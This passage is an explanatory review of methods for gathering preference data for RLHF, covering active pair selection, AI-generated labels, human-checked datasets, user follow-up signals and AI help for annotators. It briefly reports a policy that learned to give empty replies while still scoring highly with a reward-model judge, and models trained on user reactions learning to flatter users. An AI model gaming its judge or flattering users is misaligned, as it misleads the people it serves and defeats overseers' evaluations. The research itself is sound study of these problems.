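They put the gains from earlier active methods at two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, describes one of these methods. It also used an ensemble to choose pairs, but updated only the reward model, not the policy.

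### Whether uncertain pairs are just disputed pairs

A reward model may be uncertain about which of two replies people prefer because it has too little data or because people disagree. More labels help only in the first case. If annotators are evenly split, even a perfect reward model will predict a 50% chance that an annotator prefers either reply, and another label won't improve that prediction.

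Comparing the predictions of several reward models can separate the two cases. The expected information from a label is the entropy (uncertainty in bits) of their average prediction, minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. In each row below, the average prediction is 50%:

| Predicted chance that people prefer reply A | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Half of the models predict 90%, half 10% | 0.53 bits |
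| Half predict 60%, half 40% | 0.03 bits |
| All predict 50% | 0 bits |

DeepMind's rule would put these pairs in the same order. In theory, it therefore avoids pairs on which people are evenly divided, as long as the models disagree only where they lack data.

Choosing comparisons by the reward model's uncertainty did not help in an early test with real human labels. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used an ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons from OpenAI's summary dataset. Picking the pairs on which the ensemble's predictions varied most was no better than picking at random. Picking the pairs with predictions closest to 50% was no better than random either, possibly because people disagreed about many of them.

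The researchers then replaced the human labels with those of a model whose exact probabilities they knew, to measure the ensemble's errors. Variation among the ensemble's predictions correlated only weakly with its errors, at 0.25 with three models and 0.36 with 42. With 42 models, it explained about 13% of the variation in error. The researchers suspected that the models were too alike because they had all started from the same language model. DeepMind's fixed random networks are meant to keep the predictions more varied.

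Another problem was that selected batches repeated prompts. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) reused the same human labels and found that choosing pairs by expected information alone still did not beat random selection on Reddit posts. Only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct. When the researchers also favoured prompts unlike those already chosen, they needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles, making each label worth 1.5 and 3.1 random ones, respectively.

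Part of that gain may come from avoiding repeated prompts. The Reddit data had only about 14,000 different prompts for 93,000 comparisons, whereas a developer with plenty of prompts can use each one once. Melo and colleagues measured how well a reward model predicted choices but did not test whether it trained a better policy.

Other evidence on disagreement is less direct. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) compared 11 measures of difficulty across 29 models and found that the estimates used in active learning often do not match how much annotators disagree. This suggests that a model's uncertainty does not simply reflect annotator disagreement. But *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a study of simulated control tasks, reports that active selection did not beat random selection when the labels came from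 a crowd of people.

A developer can check its own project by having a second annotator label a few hundred selected pairs and a few hundred random ones. Suppose the annotators agree on 72.6% of the random pairs but only 63% of the selected ones. By the earlier formula, a label then carries 0.36 bits for a random pair and 0.20 bits for a selected one. Selection would be worthwhile only if training on the selected pairs improved the reward model's scoring of other replies enough to make up for the lost information.

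### The reward model and the policy need different pairs

The most informative pair for a reward model can be a poor one for training a policy directly. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 language models answer each prompt and compared several rules for choosing two of the answers. An AI judge supplied the labels. The researchers used the resulting pairs both to train a reward model and to train a policy with DPO. The table shows the gain over the starting model in percentage points:

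| Rule for choosing pairs | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse policy than choosing pairs at random. On the reward model test, the two methods differed by less than two points, which the researchers treated as noise. Pairs with large expected differences in quality worked best for both the policy and the reward model. Policies did better with 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than with 60,000 random ones.

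A policy trained directly on pairs learns to imitate the chosen reply and avoid the rejected one, so it benefits when one is clearly better. A reward model also has to learn the boundary between good and bad replies. DeepMind's system can meet both needs because people label the uncertain pairs, and the policy also trains on the replies that the reward model scores highest and lowest. The 30 models in Melikidze and colleagues' study probably also produced replies that varied more in quality than a single policy's do, so the study's rule may help less with on-policy data.

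However, choosing pairs with a large predicted difference in quality does not guarantee better results. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) reported in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that an active version of DPO learned faster and reached better results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method first chose prompts on which the policy's replies were most unpredictable, then pairs with a large predicted difference. With GPT-5 as the judge, policies trained on these pairs beat the starting model 49.0% of the time, compared with 54.7% for policies trained on random pairs. Across the other judges and tasks, neither active nor random selection was consistently better.

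Oh and colleagues suggest that replies from the current policy are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to work well. Their active selection method did prevent some failures with weak judges. On harmlessness, random selection sometimes destroyed a 2-billion-parameter policy's general abilities, while active selection preserved them.

They also show why a judge's win rate can mislead. In one run, a policy gradually stopped answering until all 16 sampled replies were empty, yet the reward model used as the judge scored it above the starting model more than 70% of the time. DeepMind's simulated annotator was much stronger than this judge, but people also need to check its win rates.

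Rules for choosing which replies to compare can also fail by favouring uncertain replies instead of uncertain comparisons. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with one good reply and two poor ones. They proved that a policy that favours uncertain replies can keep comparing the two poor ones for an extremely long time, which never reveals that the third is better. They propose comparing a reply from the current policy with one from the previous version. DeepMind's rule avoids this mistake by measuring uncertainty about each pair directly.

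### Keeping annotators in a live training loop

Updating the models after every 64 choices is easy with a simulated annotator, but human annotators would have to wait between rounds. Suppose 64 annotators each make one quick comparison per round. The next round cannot start until the slowest annotator has finished and the system has updated the models and written new replies. If the slowest annotator takes three minutes and the system takes another three (both figures are illustrative), a round takes six minutes.

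Collecting 20,000 choices takes about 313 rounds, or 31 hours. Paying 64 people $20 an hour for that time costs about $40,000. Only $6,300 of that is for making comparisons, and the rest is for waiting. Collecting 200,000 choices offline would cost about $63,000, so paying people to wait would reduce the saving from $57,000 to $23,000.

The developer could reduce the wait by letting annotators label one batch while the models train on the previous one, or by using larger batches. Either way, people compare replies from a slightly older policy. Melo and colleagues argue that large projects need many people labelling at once and that updating large models often is too expensive. Their method selects whole batches and retrains only small networks on top of a fixed language model.

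Choosing the pairs also takes computing time. Oh and colleagues measured 181 seconds for each cycle of selection and training, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. They concluded that the small gains did not justify the extra time. The extra time is easier to justify when people provide the labels, because even 64 quick comparisons cost about $20 in wages.

A live loop is also hard to use when a vendor delivers labels weekly and the checks come later. If the models update within minutes, a careless label affects the policy and the choice of the next pairs before anyone can reject it. In a conversation, the annotator would also have to wait for the model to generate 16 replies at every turn, which Anthropic's annotators found slow.

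These studies also measure savings in labels rather than labeling time. If the selected pairs take longer to judge than random ones, wages fall by a smaller percentage than the number of labels.

### Marking what is good and bad in each reply

The second method asks annotators for more detail about what they have already read. In a December 2025 study, CH-Wang and colleagues timed plain choices at 419 seconds. When they also asked annotators to mark passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons from a list, the task took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. On average, annotators marked 4.7 disliked passages per reply but only 0.5 liked ones.

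The language model that wrote the reply then revised its disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each revision gave a new training pair, with the edited version preferred. Two replies averaging 4.7 disliked passages each give 9.4 such pairs, or 10.4 counting the annotator's original choice between the two replies.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different kinds of pairs and had four people compare the results. They reported the outcome as Elo ratings:

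| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Plain choices between two replies | 277 | 1465 |
| Original reply and fully revised reply | 277 | 1612 |
| Single edits, reduced to the same number | 277 | 1620 |
| All single edits | 1,303 | 1634 |

The model trained on all the edits scored 169 Elo points higher than the one trained on plain choices, which means that people should prefer its replies about 73% of the time. The size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points, because the ratings come from 263 comparisons among seven models. An AI judge that made many more comparisons also found a large gap.

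Most of the improvement did not come from having more pairs. Using 1,303 edits instead of 277 added only 14 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The revised replies were probably more useful because they corrected specific faults, whereas two ordinary replies often have different strengths and weaknesses. A developer could get nearly the same result by pairing each marked reply only with its final revision.

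Ten derived pairs are therefore not worth ten independent judgements. Like the pairs in a ranking, they share a prompt and an annotator, and most of their text is the same. If the annotator misunderstood the question, all ten may contain the same mistake. By the earlier formula for related examples, ten pairs with a correlation of 0.5 (again only an illustration) are worth 1.8 independent ones. Nobody compared the versions before and after each edit, so the preferred label rests on the assumption that the language model fixed the fault without introducing another. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some intermediate versions may be worse than the original.

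Annotators agreed moderately on which reply was better, but they showed negligible agreement on which exact passages to mark and why. The researchers point out that annotators were not asked to mark every fault, so an unmarked passage does not mean the annotator approved of it. But a developer that uses only one annotator per reply will train on whatever that person happened to notice.

Training on such similar pairs with ordinary DPO sometimes ruined the model when the two versions differed by a single edit. The researchers got their best results with a different loss function.

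Marking passages adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a comparison when the reading takes longer. It added 36 seconds to a seven-minute comparison. The same 36 seconds would raise the cost of a 57-second comparison by 63%, but only by about 7% for a new annotator who joins a conversation at the tenth turn and needs about eight minutes to read and judge it. Marking may therefore suit long conversations, and it could also show where a conversation went wrong, but CH-Wang and colleagues tested it only on single replies.

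## Labels from AI models and from ordinary users

Even with well-chosen pairs, a developer still has to pay people to read them. AI feedback avoids this by having a language model make the comparisons. Alternatively, people can check a small set of labels, and language models can extend their judgements to a much larger set. A developer can also learn from ordinary users, who show what they like and dislike as they talk to a chatbot.

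### Replacing the annotator with a language model

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, an early test of AI feedback, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained some policies on human labels and others on labels from PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time. They gave PaLM 2 the text and both replies, and it generated its reasoning followed by "1" or "2". The researchers recorded the probability of each answer. A label of 60% to 40% shows that the choice was close, which a single human choice cannot show. Because the order of the replies in the prompt often affects a model's choice, the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

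People then judged the trained policies:

| What people judged | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: how often they beat the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: how often replies beat the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of replies judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, which would cut the cost of a 32-cent comparison to about 3 cents. Models and prices have changed since 2023, so the ratio is now only a rough guide.

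Larger models were better labellers. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 agreed with human choices 78.0% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. The researchers tested PaLM 2 only on pairs where the human annotator was very confident, so the 78% is not directly comparable with the 73–77% agreement between people that they set it against. The smallest model's labels were still useful. People preferred summaries by a policy trained on them to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for a policy trained on the largest model's labels.

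The researchers also tried leaving out the reward model and having the smallest PaLM 2 score every reply from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model was trained on the same labeller's preferences. Direct scoring does not depend on comparisons of an older policy's replies, but the developer has to run the labelling model on every reply. Combining human and AI labels was no better than using human labels alone, although the researchers thought other ways of combining them might work.

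AI feedback makes very large datasets affordable. For *TaP*, a 2025 project on Chinese preference data, Jin, Shen and colleagues had 65 language models answer each prompt and kept five varied replies, which make ten pairs. GPT-4 scored the replies in each pair for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, in both orders. This produced 261,874 labelled pairs, which would cost about $84,000 in wages if people labelled them at 32 cents each. GPT-4 was too expensive to use on every prompt, so open models labelled the rest.

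Jin and colleagues used DPO to train models on the GPT-4 labels, and these models scored higher on a test of Chinese than models trained on an older, human-labelled dataset. However, the older dataset had only 16,918 pairs and shorter replies, and AI judges marked the test, so the comparison does not show that GPT-4's labels were better than human labels for the same pairs.

### Why high agreement can hide a shared bias

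Jin and colleagues also had three doctoral students label 300 of the pairs and compared their choices with those of six language models:

| Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two students | 77–80% |
| A student and a model | 74–90% |
| Two models | 90–96% |

The 90% agreement between a student and a model was the highest of 18 such rates, which averaged 83%. Models therefore agreed with students slightly more often than students agreed with each other.

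The models agreed with each other even more, either because they were all accurate or because they made the same mistakes. If all errors were independent, the agreement formula would imply that each student was right about 88% of the time and each model about 96%, so a student and a model should agree on about 85% of pairs. They actually agreed on 83%, which is close, but 300 pairs are too few to rule out a small bias that the models share. The estimate is also rough because the students could call two replies tied.

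Even a small shared bias can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose a person and a language model each label 100 pairs and get 90 right. The person's ten mistakes are random, so they partly cancel out in training. The model makes all ten of its mistakes by choosing a long, poor reply over a short, good one. A reward model trained on the model's labels can therefore learn to reward length. A policy trained to get high scores will then write longer replies to everything, so a fault in 10% of the labels can affect nearly all of its output. Adding more AI judges with the same bias does not help, because they make the same mistakes.

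Reward models used as labellers have similar faults. In *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), a reward model's labels matched the majority choice of human judges in 71.4% of cases. The researchers suggest that the mismatches may be partly due to the reward model's bias towards length, style and fluency.

*Too Late to Prune* (2026) reports a difference that appeared in human ratings but not in scores from a panel of AI models. The study compared creative proposals from teams that had access to AI at different stages of their work. Ten leading language models from five families scored the proposals, and their team scores had a correlation of 0.61 with those of human raters. Both sets of scores showed that access to AI helped. The human scores also showed an advantage of 0.59 standard deviations for early over late access, because the raters thought the late-access proposals were less original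 and fitted the task less well. In the models' scores, this difference was almost zero (−0.08).

Lee and colleagues warn that training can amplify a labelling model's biases. They recommend treating labels from carefully trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

### A small checked set behind a large one

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues used people to find and correct the faults in AI labels. They started with public preference datasets, whose labels came from many sources and were often unreliable. The first stage repeated these steps eight times:

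1. People check a small set of pairs. A language model first writes notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how controversial the choice is and what a good reply needs. Annotators correct the notes as well as the label.
2. The researchers train a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and test it on the human-checked ones.
3. The system looks for unchecked pairs similar to those that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
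4. Several language models label these new pairs. Their prompts include similar human-checked pairs as examples, and the system combines their votes.

The number of pairs fetched in step 3 depends on the probability p that the reward model assigned to the human choice. If p is 0.5 or less, the system fetches up to eight similar pairs. Otherwise it fetches 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs when p is 0.6 and one when p is 0.95. Most of the new labels therefore go to the kinds of text on which the reward model predicts human choices poorly.

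The first stage produced about a million pairs. In the second, the system went through millions more without human help. One filter kept a pair only if its existing label matched the prediction of a reward model trained solely on human-checked pairs. The label also had to match either the latest reward model or the language models.

Adding many of the rejected pairs back with their labels reversed raised the best model's average score on seven tests from 85.8 to 88.6. The original labels on those pairs must often have been wrong, since reversing random labels would not have helped.

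If the team collected 80,000 to 120,000 human labels, as estimated earlier, the final dataset of 26 million pairs has more than 200 pairs for each one. The ratio is high partly because the public pairs already had labels, so the system only had to filter and correct them.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the process separately in the first round. Filtering the new pairs with language models but no human examples raised the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked pairs added 0.9 points over AI labelling without them. These results agree with the earlier finding that 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement. By contrast, 290,000 pairs from an early version of the curated data were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had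 70 billion parameters.

A separate experiment tested how much help the human annotators needed. The same people labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions:

| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two replies | 0.4 |
| Also the notes and guidelines for each pair | 1.1 |
| Also the full rules, search engines and language models | 3.2 |

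The 0.4-point gain may not be real, because the researchers had allowed the three sets to differ by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. Human labels made quickly and without aids may therefore add almost nothing to a reward model that is already good. The full procedure gave eight times the gain, so it could be worth the money even if each label took several times as long.

The "human" labels here were made with a good deal of help from AI. Annotators could consult language models as long as they made the final choice themselves. The experiments also covered only one round and used the language models of 2025. A stronger labelling model might need fewer human examples, although it could still have biases that only people would notice.

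### Reading preferences from follow-up messages

In a conversation, each user message after the first can indicate whether the previous reply was any good, since the user may thank the model, correct it or reword the same request. A ten-turn conversation has nine such messages, while a conversation with only one question has none. The user knows what they wanted and has already read the reply, so the developer doesn't have to pay someone else to read it.

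*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned these reactions into training data, using 148,715 conversations between ChatGPT and its users. GPT-4 checked the conversations for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out an error. About 13% contained at least one sign. When a user complained, the researchers used the conversation up to that point as the prompt and the reply before the complaint as the rejected one. GPT-4 then summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote a new reply to serve as the preferred one. In another version of the dataset, the model being trained wrote both replies but was given the summary only when writing the preferred one. The method produced 20,281 pairs in total.

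The user never saw the preferred reply, so only the rejection comes from a real person. GPT-4 can also misread the user's reaction, especially complaints, which the method mainly relies on. Its agreement with human experts had a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction but 0.50 for dissatisfaction, although people did not agree with each other much better.

The pairs still improved the models trained on them. Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, won 32.4% of comparisons on Arena Hard after training on the GPT-4 version, up from 15.4%. It reached 30.5% after training on a similar number of prompts from UltraFeedback with new GPT-4 replies and labels. Results for other models were less consistent. Qwen 2 did better with UltraFeedback on one general test and with the user data on another. AI judges scored all these tests, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether users would have been happier.

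A follow-up message can be a poor guide to the quality of a reply:

- Users often say nothing about a good reply and just ask their next question. *WildFeedback* contains more than three complaints for every expression of satisfaction, so it says more about the users who complain than about the rest.
- Some thank the model out of politeness before they have tried its advice.
- Others complain because the model refused a harmful request. Shi and colleagues added a safety instruction when generating preferred replies, but they acknowledge that it cannot catch everything.

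Users can also reward flattery. Someone who shares a business plan with a serious flaw may thank the model for praising the plan and object if it points out the flaw. Training on these reactions would teach the model to praise bad plans. Similarly, when a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is mistaken, the method may treat that answer as the rejected reply and have GPT-4 write one that gives the user what they asked for. A paid annotator with a search engine has less reason to prefer the flattering reply and a better chance of noticing the error.

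### Estimating which users choose carefully

Some chatbots occasionally show a user two replies and ask which is better. This gives the developer a comparison from the person who wrote the question, but many users may click on either reply just to continue. A developer can't easily check for this with test questions, because users choose their own prompts.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two replies from different models, one stronger than the other. Careful users should choose the stronger model's reply more often, and careless ones about half the time. In their formula, the chance that a user picks the stronger model is

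½ + η(μ − ½),

where μ is how often its reply is really better, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons and a random clicker in about 25. A user with η = 0.5 would pick it in about 31.

Fifty choices are a small sample, so the method also uses other users' choices. It starts with a guess about how common attentive users are, estimates each person's attentiveness from that guess and their choices, then uses these estimates to improve the guess. It repeats this until the estimates barely change. The developer can then discard the choices of the least attentive users.

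In tests with 400 simulated users making 50 choices each, Cai and Li removed the least attentive fifth of users. On UltraFeedback prompts, with one mix of careful and careless users, policies trained on the remaining choices beat the starting model 67% of the time, compared with 63% for policies trained on all choices. On HelpSteer3 prompts, the gain was between one and six points, depending on the mix. Stricter filtering worked better when more users were careless, but removing too many users left too little data.

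When both replies came from the same model, the method could not identify careful users, and filtering brought no improvement. A very wide gap in quality between the two models makes careful users easy to identify, but the weaker replies can be so poor that the policy learns less from the pairs. Users also sometimes get a worse reply than they would have without the weaker model.

These experiments simulated careful users with a reward model and careless ones with random choices. Real users also differ in taste. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the stronger model gives the better reply equally often for every user, so someone who prefers the weaker model's short replies would look careless. The method also cannot detect flattery, so if the stronger model flatters more, users who like being flattered will look especially attentive.

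### Whether AI judges can take over long conversations

A language model can read a ten-turn conversation in seconds, so AI feedback would remove most of the rereading time that makes human labels for late turns expensive. In *AMULET*, Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's judgements are good enough, using conversations with at least four user messages and two candidates for the final reply. On Anthropic's human-labelled test data, GPT-4o chose the reply people had preferred 55.7% of the time.

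In this test, GPT-4o saw each pair in both orders and had to choose correctly both times, so random guessing would have scored only 25%. An inconsistent judge scored much lower than it would have if it had judged each pair only once.

Ramnath and colleagues raised accuracy to 64.1% by having GPT-4o analyse the conversation first. It identified the purpose of each message, such as asking a question, giving thanks or complaining, and then chose a reply. If its choice changed when the order of the replies was reversed, it compared them on twelve principles of good conversation, such as relevance and giving enough information. If its choices still disagreed, it made an ordinary judgement with an explanation. The best reward model scored 68.7% by itself, but it scored each reply separately and did not have to choose correctly in both orders.

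Anthropic's training data had enough long conversations to measure the effect of length:

| Judge | Four or more turns | Seven or more turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 57.6% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o, with all three steps | 66.2% | 63.3% |
| Best reward model | 67.4% | 66.1% |

Accuracy fell in longer conversations, but only slightly for the reward model. Annotators' mistakes also limit these scores to about 75.5%, by the earlier estimate. GPT-4o scored about 75% on data from *WildFeedback*, but GPT-4 helped create those pairs, so this score is weaker evidence of agreement with people.

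AI judges have also done fairly well at comparing whole conversations. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, had students hold everyday conversations of 2 to 10 turns with two chatbots. Five researchers judged the results, and their majority vote set the label. Four leading models of the time matched that label on 78–81% of pairs excluding ties, and on 65–68% including them.

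Tang and colleagues then trained a small evaluator on about 11,000 pairs of conversations labelled by five AI judges, estimating each judge's reliability during training. The evaluator matched the human majority on 82% of pairs without ties and cost much less than asking several large models each time. Evaluators like this could supply the conversation-level labels that the MUSIC researchers considered too expensive to collect from people. They would still have any bias that all five judges share, because the method estimates each judge's reliability partly by comparing it with the others.

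The 2026 study of emotional intelligence described earlier also found that AI models were slightly less accurate late in a conversation. None of these studies measured how often a judge misses an important fact from an early message, such as a nut allergy. A judge could make this mistake often and still have high average accuracy, because most choices do not depend on such a fact.

### Giving the human judge an AI assistant

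A model could also assist the annotator by reading the conversation and writing a critique for them to check. For example, the model might flag a reply that recommends almond cake and quote the message where the user mentioned an allergy. Checking the quotation takes seconds, rather than the minutes needed to read the conversation. But an annotator who relies on the critique will miss the allergy if the critique leaves it out.

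In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how AI help changes human judgements. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions with known answers. Some questions were about facts or unsafe plans, and 800 were about multi-turn conversations. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the study used their most common answer.

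In one form of help, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into parts, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Both methods have people check a model's work, though neither is quite the same as a critique of two replies.

| Human accuracy | Without help | With help |
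|---|---|---|
| All questions, list of answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All questions, divided into parts | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Claude got wrong, list of answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong, divided into parts | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people did better on questions that Claude had got right but much worse on those it had got wrong. They corrected about 500 of Claude's errors without help, but only about 280 with the list of answers. These corrections are the main reason for a developer that already has AI labels to pay people.

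On the conversation questions, when Claude's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 16% of people who chose from the list picked the right one. The list did not show which answer was Claude's first choice, so the reason Claude gave for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive. Gemini often left people with little to do. On one set of factual questions, it filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Spending more time on a question did not reliably improve accuracy.

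The results varied between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. On one factual test, the list of answers lowered accuracy by 26 points, perhaps partly because Claude could not search the web when it wrote the list. The researchers did not treat the comparison as a controlled experiment, so other differences between the conditions may explain some of the changes. The questions also had correct answers, unlike many preference comparisons.

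Liu and colleagues found that giving annotators tools clearly helped. This may be because the tools gave them evidence about the replies and not only a model's verdict. Shi, Christ and colleagues suggest the same approach for future work, citing an earlier study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice.

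In a long conversation, the model could quote the earlier user messages that matter for the choice as evidence, without saying which reply is better. An annotator could then see the nut allergy without rereading twenty messages, if the model had included it.
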